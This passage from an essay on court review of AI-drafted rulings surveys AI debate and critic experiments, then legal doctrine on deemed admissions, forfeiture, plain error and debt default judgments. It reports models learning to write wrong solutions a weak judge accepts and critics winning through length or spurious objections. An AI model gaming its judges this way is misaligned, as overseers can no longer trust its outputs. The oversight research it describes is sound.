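Errors of law can also harm people in later cases. A draft may misstate a general rule in a passage that doesn't affect the result, so neither side has a reason to spend money correcting it. Another judge may then rely on the misstatement, or another AI draft may repeat it. The plaintiffs in a second lawsuit relied on the faulty CorMedix opinion in this way.

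Courts could also let outsiders flag errors. This would work best for someone like the neighbour, whom the court can identify and who has a field to lose. It would work less well when an error does a little harm to many people. US agencies already invite public comments on proposed regulations, but Murphy (2012) argues that regulated parties can generally use their procedural rights more forcefully than public interest groups can. And no one can notify the future litigants whom a misstated rule will hurt. The reviewer would therefore have to check a draft's general statements of law, and its findings about people outside the case, even when neither party flags them.

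## Experiments with AI debaters and critics

Only a few experiments have compared human adversaries with a neutral investigator. AI researchers have run many more on a related idea, in which language models argue against each other or criticise an answer before a person or a weaker model judges.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems. Both see the same question and each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Developers train the systems by having them play repeatedly and rewarding the winner.

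In one of the paper's examples, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point on which the argument ends, not everything about both places.

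The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a whole story because an opponent can refute it by finding one flaw. For example, if a contractor overstates the total of 1,024 invoices, its opponent can ask for a separate total for each half of the pile. At least one of those totals must be false, so the opponent identifies it and the contractor has to split that half again. After ten splits they are arguing about a single invoice, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues used the same halving method to show how a judge who can check only one number could settle a dispute about how many primes are below an enormous limit.

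Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture and identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer. This supports requiring a party that opposes a flag to say how the passage should read. The debaters could not fake a pixel, and Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge cannot be false.

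### How critique works

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built to check computer code. CriticGPT quotes a passage of the code and attaches a comment explaining the problem, much as a party would when flagging an error in a decision. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded their changes, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell which critiques had found them.

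CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that did not exist. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include both the real one and false ones. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's list often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

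OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people reviewed "flawless" answers again without a critique, they substantially lowered the rating of only 6%. The critic was a good guide to which answers needed more attention, but about three-quarters of its objections led to no substantial change.

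*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with enough evidence for someone to check it within a set budget, which is nearly the definition of a flag. The paper also allows a critic to object that an answer omits so many steps that nobody could check it within the budget. A challenge form could allow the same objection. If a draft award said only that the subcontractor's notice was "defective", the subcontractor could not tell which fact or rule was wrong, but it could flag the missing explanation.

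### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

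| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues estimated that people who read the whole story would score at least 89%, so human judges did nearly as well with the debate as they would have by reading the story. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

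Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks and found a narrower benefit. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. Compared with a judge answering alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On mathematics, coding and logic, where everyone saw the same material, it helped slightly or not at all. Even on the tasks with a hidden text, judges did better when they were given the text to read than when they relied on the debate.

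A reviewer who has not read a 2,000-page record is in much the same position as the judge who cannot see the story. The subcontractor can point the reviewer to the date on exhibit 7, and the reviewer can check it. The evidence that debate helps is weaker for a question like the site manager's authority, if the reviewer has read the contract and both briefs and still finds the question hard.

### When criticism helps the judge

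Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a design closer to party challenge. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, which could see everything, judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

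The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the failed pairings, the judge checked less once it had the criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but human reviewers could plausibly fail in the same way. A busy reviewer might accept a party's confident claim of error without opening the exhibit.

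Rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. This result may not carry over to letting the other party answer each flag, because the model that solved the problem had no private information to offer in reply, whereas the contractor knows that the subcontractor's email went to the site instead of head office.

A critic can help a system more capable than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model gave better answers when it revised them using critiques from a weaker model. Randomly chosen critiques helped less, and the worst critiques eventually made its answers slightly worse than they were with no critique. An ordinary litigant could therefore improve a draft by a system far more capable at law, as long as the litigant's flags are good.

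Critics rewarded for winning can also learn to persuade the judge without finding real errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Over time, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they also trained it to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but also prevented some useful explanation. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the paper cites, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

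A debt collector or insurer that contests thousands of AI drafts could learn a reviewer's weaknesses in much the same way, an advantage that a worker who appeals once would not have.

### Trials with human judges

Two trials published in October 2026 suggest that people judge debates less well when there is no text to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read the arguments, and chose again.

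Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still poor given that guessing would give 50%. A single adviser produced no improvement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but having them discuss the question added nothing. Most of the AI judges in the same project gained little from debate, and some became less accurate.

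*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to fact-finding in court. Each of the 369 participants read a debate in which one AI system accused the culprit in a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a logical fallacy, technical jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to influence how participants read the rest. These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI model, so everyday rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

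Participants were right 63% of the time when the true accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the trial used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of the gap may come from two of the stories being harder. People who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may simply have been more careful people, but the result gives some reason to require every flag to cite an exhibit.

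### How well experts locate errors

Recchia and colleagues built test sets in which experts had marked the errors, so that researchers can check whether judges find the actual mistake in a bad answer. One set has 40 AI-written arguments about ten questions on contracts and evidence, adapted from a bar exam guide. Three US lawyers reviewed every sentence in their field. At least two of the three considered 196 of the 522 sentences flawed, and only one objected to another 103.

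An expert working alone recognised 82% of the 196 flawed sentences and wrongly objected to about 4% of the sound ones. An AI model judged that the expert's explanation of the flaw matched the lawyers' only 59% of the time. These are among the few figures on how well people find errors in AI-written legal text, and they probably overstate how well parties would do. The test left out the 103 disputed sentences and asked the expert to judge every other one, whereas a party has to decide which parts of a long draft to check. The older models that wrote the arguments also made far more errors than a court would tolerate.

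Faulty reasoning was especially hard to identify when the conclusion was right. When programmers reviewed explanations of computer programs, their descriptions of the flaw matched the reference description 60% of the time if the explanation reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% if it reached the right one. The programmers may have disagreed about what counted as the flaw, which would also make it hard for a reviewer to rule on a flag.

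### Flaws that neither side can find

The halving method for the invoices works only if the opponent knows which half contains the error. Suppose a draft award calculates a company's lost profits from 400 assumptions about prices, staff and sales, and the total is five times what the company has ever earned. The opponent can see that something is wrong, but each assumption looks reasonable, and checking them all would cost more than the claim is worth. The award will stand if the reviewer requires the opponent to identify a specific error.

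AI researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a version in which one debater breaks a question into many smaller ones and answers them so that only one answer is wrong. Neither debater can find the wrong answer with a feasible amount of computation, but the debater who built the argument can benefit from the error without knowing where it is.

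The paper's solution is to let the opponent estimate how likely each smaller answer is to be right, instead of having to find the wrong one. As a simplified example, if one of 100 answers is wrong and nobody can tell which, the opponent gives each a 99% chance of being right. The first debater can't show that any estimate is mistaken, because it can't locate the error either. But the estimates add up to one expected error, so a conclusion that needs all 100 answers to be right is unsafe. The paper offers mathematical proofs, and nobody appears to have tried the method on legal disputes.

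In the original debate proposal, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a theoretical paper, presents versions of debate in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount, even if a dishonest opponent uses vastly more. Courts cannot offer a similar guarantee to a litigant facing a richer opponent.

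Courts could still borrow the idea of challenging an argument as a whole. For example, a party could flag a company's lost-profits figure because it is five times the profit from the company's best year and because the draft decision treats 400 uncertain assumptions as certain. The reviewer could then require the company to justify the figure or have someone recalculate it by a simpler method.

### Real parties compared with AI debaters

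In most of these experiments, the two debaters are copies of the same model with the same information. Real parties know different things about their dispute, some of which aren't in the record. This knowledge can help them catch factual errors, an advantage the experiments don't measure, but it doesn't help them check citations.

Copies of a model are also equally skilled, yet weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of error in Khan and colleagues' human trials. Such arguments will probably cause errors more often when a law firm faces someone without a lawyer.

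AI debaters usually have nothing to gain except winning the point. A party cares about the whole result, legal fees, delay and perhaps its future business with the other side. It may leave an error alone because correcting it isn't worth the money, or flag a correct passage to postpone payment. Irving and colleagues point out that, unlike in legal argument, their debaters may choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer, which opponents in a dispute over money are unlikely to do.

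In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. Litigants rarely cooperate this readily, so courts use requests for admission to force them to.

Developers can also train a model on thousands of debates, while many litigants will see only one draft ruling in their lives. Simple instructions might partly make up for this lack of practice. Partway through one medical test, Recchia and colleagues told clinicians that the AI model whose answers they were reviewing got only 20% of the questions right. The one clinician who reviewed every answer then agreed with the model less often and was right 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians did no better than before, and the one clinician's improvement may have come from practice, so this is only weak evidence that a warning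 label on AI drafts would help.

### What carries over to party challenge

The findings about human judges apply best to party challenges, because the reviewer is also a person weighing opposed arguments. They support using short flags tied to a source that neither side can fake. They also suggest that reviewers should open the source themselves, and that long or technical flags may persuade reviewers for the wrong reasons. All of this applies whether a person or a machine wrote the flag.

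The critic experiments apply most directly to parties who use AI to look for errors. Such a party will probably catch more errors than it would alone, but it will also receive false objections, which it should remove before filing. It is well placed to judge objections about facts it knows first-hand, but without a lawyer it may be unable to judge objections about the law and might file all of them or none. If both parties use the model that wrote the draft, they may both miss the same errors that the model missed when drafting.

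The accuracy figures do not carry over to party challenges. In nearly all the debates, one debater was assigned to argue for the correct answer, so the judge heard a case for it. If neither party notices an error in a draft decision, the reviewer hears nothing about it. The hope that training will make honesty the winning strategy also doesn't apply in court, because nobody trains the parties.

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the honest side more. But judges became less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive. If a company hires a better lawyer and the worker it dismissed has no one to represent them, the reviewer's situation is closer to the single-adviser case, so the better lawyer may make the reviewer less accurate.

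## What an unchallenged passage proves

Party challenges save a judge time only on passages that nobody flags. Courts already attach consequences to such silence. If a litigant ignores a request for admission, the court treats the statement as true. If a litigant doesn't object to a magistrate judge's report, an appeals court may refuse to hear the complaint later. Both consequences apply whether or not the statement or report was right, but a judge about to adopt an unflagged passage needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

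### Deemed admissions

Under *Rule 36*, a statement that a party leaves unanswered for 30 days is deemed admitted. It is then "conclusively established" in that case, though nobody can use the admission against the party in another one. An admission is therefore stronger than evidence, which the other side can rebut. According to the American Bar Association, courts reject evidence that contradicts an admission. They recognise that this is harsh but consider it necessary to resolve cases in an orderly way.

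A judge may let a party withdraw an admission if withdrawal would help the court decide the case on its merits and the judge is not persuaded that it would prejudice the side that obtained the admission.

In one Florida case, a judge treated a county's missed deadline as an admission of a claim that the county had denied from the start. Michael Perez, an undercover detective, was chasing robbery suspects on foot when a fellow officer's police car hit him. He sued Miami-Dade County, alleging that it had a practice of letting officers use excessive force, including running suspects down. The county denied this in its formal answer. But Perez had also sent the county his complaint, almost word for word, as a request for admissions, and the county didn't respond in time. Its lawyer later said that a serious mental health condition had left him unable to do his job. Because the judge held that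 the county had admitted the practice, the jury decided only the damages. It awarded $5.7 million.

Tjoflat's (2002) opinion for the appeals court in *Perez v. Miami-Dade County* set that judgment aside. The trial judge had asked whether the lawyer had a good excuse instead of applying the two conditions for withdrawal. Perez had relied on the admissions for only six days and had always known that the county disputed them. Tjoflat explained that having to prove one's own case doesn't count as prejudice, but losing a key witness or suddenly needing new evidence can. In *Conlon v. USA* (2007), the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment because Conlon had tried to withdraw sweeping admissions on the eve of trial, when the government had already built its case on them.

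A reviewer could treat late flags in the same way. If the subcontractor discovers a week after the deadline that *Harlow Drainage* does not exist, correcting the draft would help the reviewer decide the claim on its merits, and the contractor would lose only the benefit of a fictitious case.

The Texas Supreme Court drew a further distinction in *Wheeler v. Green* (2005). Sandra Wheeler, who had no lawyer, shared custody of her daughter with the father, Darrin Green. His lawyer mailed her 64 requests for admission covering every element of his claims, 25 of them on whether a change of custody was in the child's best interest. She replied 27 days after receiving them. The time ran from the day of mailing, so she was two days late; counted from the day of receipt, she would have been three days early. The trial judge treated all 64 requests as admitted, made Green the sole managing conservator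 and found Wheeler liable for malicious prosecution.

The Texas Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that deemed admissions do little harm when they concern undisputed matters, such as whether a document is authentic, but raise due process questions when one side uses them to stop the other from presenting its case. It later helped an accountant who had answered one day late, and wrote that requests for admission should be "a tool, not a trapdoor", according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Cases determined by merits, not procedural defaults, Texas justices rule*.

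This distinction would suit AI drafts. If no party objects, a court could reasonably treat the date of an email or the authenticity of an invoice as settled. It should be much more reluctant to accept on that basis that a claim fails, especially if no human has considered the claim.

### Silence about a magistrate judge's report

An Ohio court convicted a woman of fatally shooting her common-law husband, who had beaten her several times. She asked a federal court to overturn the conviction, partly because the trial judge had excluded expert testimony on battered wife syndrome. A magistrate judge recommended rejecting her petition. He warned her prominently on the last page of his report that she would lose her right to appeal if she didn't object within ten days. She obtained more time but filed no objections, and the Sixth Circuit then refused to consider her appeal.

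The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that refusal by six votes to three in *Thomas v. Arn* (1985). It held that appeals courts may adopt such a rule, at least if litigants receive a clear warning and can ask for more time. An appeals court can still excuse a party's silence in the interests of justice.

The majority also concluded that the statute does not require a district judge to review the unchallenged parts of a report. It cited a judge who had told Congress that when no objections came in, he merely signed the magistrate's order. The committee that wrote the corresponding civil rule expected the judge to do slightly more and check for "clear error on the face of the record". This check could reveal that a draft contradicts itself, as the subcontractor's draft award did, but not that a date is wrong, because the judge would have to open the exhibit to see that.

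Courts differ on how much a party loses by not objecting. Barksdale (1996), in *Douglass v. United Services Automobile Association*, counted six federal appeals courts that refused to hear such a party on either the facts or the law, and five that were more lenient. His own court, the Fifth Circuit, had until then limited only challenges to findings of fact. It extended the limit to legal conclusions but kept an exception for plain error.

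The Fifth Circuit could keep that exception because it regarded silence as forfeiture rather than waiver. Waiver in the strict sense is the deliberate surrender of a known right, and it usually leaves an appeals court nothing to correct. A party can forfeit a right just by missing a deadline, and an appeals court may still be able to correct the error. Most parties who do not flag a passage in an AI draft will not have noticed anything wrong with it, so their silence is closer to forfeiture.

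### The plain-error exception

An appeals court can correct an error that nobody raised in time if the error meets the four conditions in *Puckett v. United States*. The party must not have deliberately waived the point. The error must be clear or obvious, and it must have affected the outcome. Even then, the court can choose whether to correct the error, and it should do so only if the error seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of judicial proceedings.

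A ruling that depends on an invented precedent should qualify for the exception. A debatable reading of a real precedent fails the second condition, as do many errors of reasoning. But the exception varies between courts, and parties can't rely on it even when a case is invented, as the dog custody dispute showed.

Rutgers Policy Lab's *An Objective Strategy* (2024) suggests that the exception rarely helps. In a preliminary analysis of New Jersey appeals alleging misconduct by prosecutors between 2010 and 2015, about one in three raised issues for the first time on appeal. Fewer than 5% of the defendants in those cases won relief. Some of their complaints were presumably weak, which may be why nobody raised them at trial, so the figure doesn't show how many good claims failed because they came late.

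New Jersey's courts also take a defence lawyer's silence about an error as evidence that it did not seem harmful at the time. The Rutgers researchers dispute this because lawyers have many other reasons to keep quiet.

### Arguments for and against penalising silence

Penalizing parties who fail to object saves courts effort. A judge can remove an invented case from a draft in minutes, whereas correcting the final judgment may take an appeal and a new hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that without a penalty, either appeals courts would have to consider complaints that no district judge had seen, or district judges would have to review every issue in every report. Judges can also use objections to find the disputed issues. The Ohio woman's petition raised several grounds, but on appeal she relied only on the expert testimony. If she had filed an objection limited to that point, the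 district judge would not have had to review the other grounds.

A second reason is finality, since the winner needs to know when the dispute is over. The third is that the penalty deters sandbagging, in which a party notices an error, says nothing, and complains only if it loses.

Brown (2020), in *Does It Matter Who Objects?*, makes the fullest case against these rules. His subject is criminal trials, but much of the argument applies to any draft decision. He points out that a party who objected and lost can have a second court review the point, while forfeiture prevents a party who missed the error from having any court review it. The rule applies however serious the error is, except where courts allow plain-error review.

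Forfeiture also gives the party an error would hurt more reason to look for it, and gives the other party more reason to stay quiet and hope it goes unnoticed. Brown compares this to an accident that either of two people could prevent. The law of accidents often puts the loss on whoever could have prevented the harm more easily, but forfeiture always puts it on the injured party. If a draft misdates an email that the contractor has in its own files, the contractor could correct the date as easily as the subcontractor could, but it risks nothing by staying quiet.

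Brown would shift the penalty for silence about most errors from the loser to the winner. A party that caused an error, or benefited from a judge's error, could no longer defend its victory by arguing that the loser had failed to object. To protect a favourable judgment, it would have to point out the error itself. If an AI draft contained a wrong date or an invented case, the winner could not rely on the loser's silence, so it would have some reason to check the passages that help it. Rulings would be less final, however, because the loser could search them for errors after the deadline. A winner who expected no appeal might also still keep quiet.

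Three justices dissented in *Thomas v. Arn*. Stevens would have allowed the appeal because the district judge had reviewed the whole record, so the appeal would not raise issues he had no chance to consider. Brennan, joined by Blackmun, argued that the statute already penalizes a party who fails to object by taking away de novo review, and that courts should not take away the appeal as well. He also quoted an earlier decision for the point that the judge must still decide whether the report is correct when no one objects.

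Brennan's last point is stronger for AI drafts. In *Thomas*, a magistrate judge working under the district court's control had considered every passage before the parties could object. Under the agentic referee, a passage that no party flags may become part of a ruling without any official having considered it.

California's guidance tells judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material that they use. Schwartz says that disclosed review by both parties, with a judge's ruling on their objections, arguably supplies those steps. She also relies on the court's prior vetting of the software. On this view, the parties' silence is some evidence that a passage is correct, but that holds only if parties usually notice errors and usually report the ones they notice. A forfeiture rule does not need this assumption, because it can be justified by judicial economy alone.

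### Motives for strategic silence

A party may have noticed an error and chosen not to flag it, most obviously because the error helps that party. Green's lawyer attached his 64 requests to his motion for judgment but didn't mention that Wheeler's answers were in the lawyer's own file, and the judge ruled without learning about them from him. The threat of losing an appeal doesn't weaken this motive, because a winning party doesn't want to appeal. As Brown argues, the threat makes matters slightly worse by rewarding the winner if the loser misses the error.

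Flagging an error can also draw attention to a weakness in the party's own case. The Rutgers researchers cite a 1981 list of reasons why lawyers don't object, including the risks of highlighting harmful evidence and helping the other side improve its argument. The list concerns trials, where a jury hears the objection. The risk may be greater when a judge reads only the challenged passages of a draft. Suppose the draft says that the warehouse worker missed six shifts instead of two, but overlooks a written warning in her personnel file. If she flags the number, the employer will answer, and the reviewer may open the file. If she stays silent, she loses the right to complain about the number later, but she may accept that to keep the warning out of sight.

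The motive for silence that most worries courts is saving an error for appeal. In *United States v. Turrietta*, the Tenth Circuit criticised a defence lawyer's "considered and measured silence" about an error at trial, said that he had compounded the error, and reviewed his client's claim only for plain error. Some lawyers do this, but there are good reasons to think that they are rare. The Library of Defense, a resource written by Oregon defence lawyers, discusses a defendant who supposedly held back a demand for a jury to keep the point for appeal. That plan would make sense only if he wanted a jury but feared that the judge would grant his demand.

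In *Henderson v. United States*, a lawyer did not object when the judge lengthened the defendant's sentence so that he could enter a prison drug programme. The law became clear only while the appeal was pending, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was soon enough for the error to count as plain. The justices doubted that their ruling would encourage lawyers to stay silent, and compared a lawyer who would do so to a unicorn. *Lawyers Are Not Unicorns*, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, explains that in practice lawyers have to object at once because few defendants will ever benefit from plain-error review.

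Forfeiture removes most of the value of saving an error for appeal, but disclosing the draft already removes much of it. A lawyer who holds back an objection at trial is betting that the jury will acquit anyway. A party reading a draft ruling knows who is winning, so the loser has little to gain by waiting. The winner may still hold back an error in case the loser's flags change the result. The court could address this by letting the winner add flags in its reply, limited to errors that would matter only if the reviewer accepted the loser's flags.

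Fear of annoying the reviewer is harder to test. The Rutgers researchers cite work suggesting that a lawyer whose objection fails may lose credibility with jurors, and they note that the decision to object can depend on how well the lawyer knows the judge. They don't measure how often these concerns keep lawyers quiet. The fear probably matters most to lawyers who appear before the same judge every month. Losing an appeal in one case may hurt such a lawyer less than losing the judge's goodwill, so forfeiture only partly offsets the fear. Showing lawyers an unedited AI draft may reduce it more, since they would be correcting a machine's work and not the judge's. This advantage shrinks once the judge has edited the draft and issued it as a tentative ruling.

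Finally, checking or objecting may cost a party more than the error does. Paul Douglass, the former employee in the case that Barksdale decided, represented himself in an age discrimination suit. He told the court that he could not afford copies of depositions that would have helped it rule. He later filed no objections to the report recommending that he lose, though the record doesn't show whether money was the reason. A rule that takes away his appeal does not make the depositions cheaper. It also doesn't make a small error worth a lawyer's time, because an appeal over a small sum is worth little to begin with.

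Forfeiture therefore works best against the motive that disclosing the draft has already weakened. It has some effect on parties who worry about drawing attention or causing annoyance, almost none on parties who can't afford to check, and no useful effect on the party that benefits from an error.

### The chance that an unflagged passage is wrong

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 passages and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate (*e*) of 10%. The parties notice 80% of the errors that hurt them (the detection rate, *d*) and are willing to flag 90% of the errors they notice (*w*), so they flag 72 of the 100 errors and leave 28. They also mistakenly flag 5% of the 900 correct passages (the false-flag rate, *f*), or 45, which leaves 855. Of the 883 passages that nobody flagged, 28 are wrong, or about 3%.

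The same calculation works for any rates:

chance that an unflagged passage is wrong = e(1 − dw) / [e(1 − dw) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Here *dw* is the catch rate. The numerator is the share of all passages that are wrong and unflagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are right and unflagged.

If the parties are never willing to flag the errors they notice, *w* is zero and all 100 errors remain unchallenged, along with the same 855 correct passages. The chance that an unchallenged passage is wrong is then 100 out of 955, or about 10.5%. That is slightly higher than the 10% before anyone read the draft, because the parties mistakenly flagged 45 correct passages and no wrong ones. The lack of a challenge is evidence that a passage is correct only if the parties are more likely to flag a wrong passage than a right one, that is, if *dw* is larger than *f*.

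| Detection (d) | Willingness (w) | False flags (f) | Wrong and unflagged | Right and unflagged | Chance that an unflagged passage is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 5% | 28 | 855 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 60% | 5% | 52 | 855 | 5.7% |
| 80% | 0% | 5% | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 28 | 630 | 4.3% |

The last row shows a possible side effect of forfeiture. Lawyers who fear forfeiting an appeal may flag every doubtful passage. In this example they catch no more errors than in the first row, but the reviewer must decide 342 flags instead of 117.

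These rates are illustrative. The detection and false-flag rates are close to those of the legal expert in Recchia and colleagues' test, but that expert had no stake in the outcome, so the test did not measure a party's willingness to flag errors. Nobody appears to have measured this for parties reading a draft decision. Even an independent check of unflagged passages would not separate errors the parties missed from errors they noticed but did not flag.

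A 3% chance of error is low for one passage but more worrying across a whole ruling. A draft with 50 unflagged passages would contain about 1.6 errors on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 80%.

The remaining errors would also differ from the ones the parties caught. Suppose half of the 100 errors are invented citations, which parties notice 95% of the time, and half are errors of reasoning, which they notice 65% of the time. The average detection rate is still 80% and 28 errors still remain, but about 21 of them are errors of reasoning. A reviewer who has time to read only some of the unflagged text should therefore read the reasoning.

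### Whose silence counts

The values of *d* and *w* must be those of the party the error would harm. The other party may have noticed the error, but it has no reason to say so, so its willingness is close to zero. A skilled law firm's silence about a passage in its client's favour is therefore almost no evidence that the passage is right.

Suppose the 1,000 passages come from rulings in disputes between employers and dismissed workers. Half the passages favour the employers and half favour the workers, with 50 errors in each half. The employers notice 90% of the errors that hurt them and flag all of those, leaving five unflagged. The workers notice 25% of the errors that hurt them and flag 80% of those, leaving 40 unflagged. Each side also flags 5% of the correct passages that go against it.

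An unflagged passage that favours a worker then has about a 1% chance of being wrong, because a capable employer has read it and let it stand. An unflagged passage that favours an employer has a chance of nearly 9%. Averaging the two groups gives 5%, which is far off for both. It would be a worse mistake to use employers' ability to detect errors and willingness to flag them in the formula for passages that favour employers, because this would put the risk at only 1% for the passages that most need checking.

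The parties have almost no willingness to challenge an error that hurts neither of them, such as the misread survey that would flood a neighbour's field, however good their lawyers are. The chance of detection is also close to zero if the party harmed by an error never reads the draft. In both cases, such errors remain in unchallenged passages at roughly the system's original rate.

A forfeiture rule ignores these differences. It would bar a worker from challenging a passage with a 9% chance of error just as firmly as an employer from challenging one with a 1% chance. A court that wanted to keep the rule could apply it in full where the silent party had a lawyer, the whole record and enough time to check. In other cases, the court could accept late flags unless they would prejudice the other side.

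## Parties without lawyers and parties who never respond

Defendants respond in about 6% of debt collection cases filed in the Los Angeles County Superior Court. In most of the others, nobody reads the creditor's papers on the debtor's behalf. If the court sent an AI draft in such a case and invited challenges, it would usually get none, even if the draft contained errors.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

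The court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. Its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each one, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them for itself. At least three law students checked each file separately, using guidelines that the Stanford-led team had written with the court's judges and attorneys. The team went by the majority view.

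At least 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed after the four-year limit or missing proof that the company owned the debt. In 10%, the company asked for more than it had claimed in its complaint, so the court should have reduced the award. In 32%, the papers contained errors that the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment, such as an address that no sworn evidence supported. If the 4% rate holds for all 30,000 requests, the court grants about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse.

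For 92 of the cases, the researchers sampled requests for judgment rather than judgments already granted, so they could see how often the court refused. The court had granted all 92, including six with defects that should have barred judgment. These files had gone through a human check that took only four minutes.

The audit could find only errors visible in the creditor's own papers. It could not show whether a debtor had already paid, or whether the company had sued someone with a similar name, because the debtor would have to say so. But many of the defects were gaps in proof, and some of these debtors probably did owe the money.

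### A trial of AI-assisted review

The same team built the AI assistant that Schwartz cites as a way to speed up checking, and tested it on 66 law students. For each legal requirement, the assistant searches the file for relevant quotations and tables, and software confirms that they appear there. The assistant writes its recommendation only after this check, and links to the pages it relied on. This order makes it harder for the assistant to invent evidence, although it can still misread what it finds.

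The students had 80 minutes of training, then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of them had the assistant. The gains that Schwartz cites, roughly 6% in accuracy and 26% in speed, are averages across all the requirements. Users gained most where the answer was hard to find in a long file. For example, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment.

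| Outcome | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refused judgment when a defect barred it (11 reviews) | 73% | 82% |
| Spotted that the award should be reduced (18 reviews) | 61% | 94% |
| Accepted cases with no defect that barred judgment | 82% | 91% |

The first two rows are based on very few defective cases, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller. In the left-hand column, students with no AI help refused most of the judgments that a defect barred, while the court had refused none of the six such judgments in its sample. The students had a checklist and more than twice as much time per case. They also wrongly rejected many sound requests, which real creditors would have complained about.

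The assistant, built on a 2025 model, was more accurate on its own than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven, a difference too small to rule out chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided. Worledge and colleagues caution that law students are not court staff, and that people who use such a tool for months may come to trust it too much or too little. They plan a year-long study at the court.

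Replacing the defendants' names with names that Americans associate with particular races and genders barely changed the assistant's accuracy. That is reassuring about names, but a debtor's address or spending might still influence the assistant.

### Insurance denials that nobody appeals

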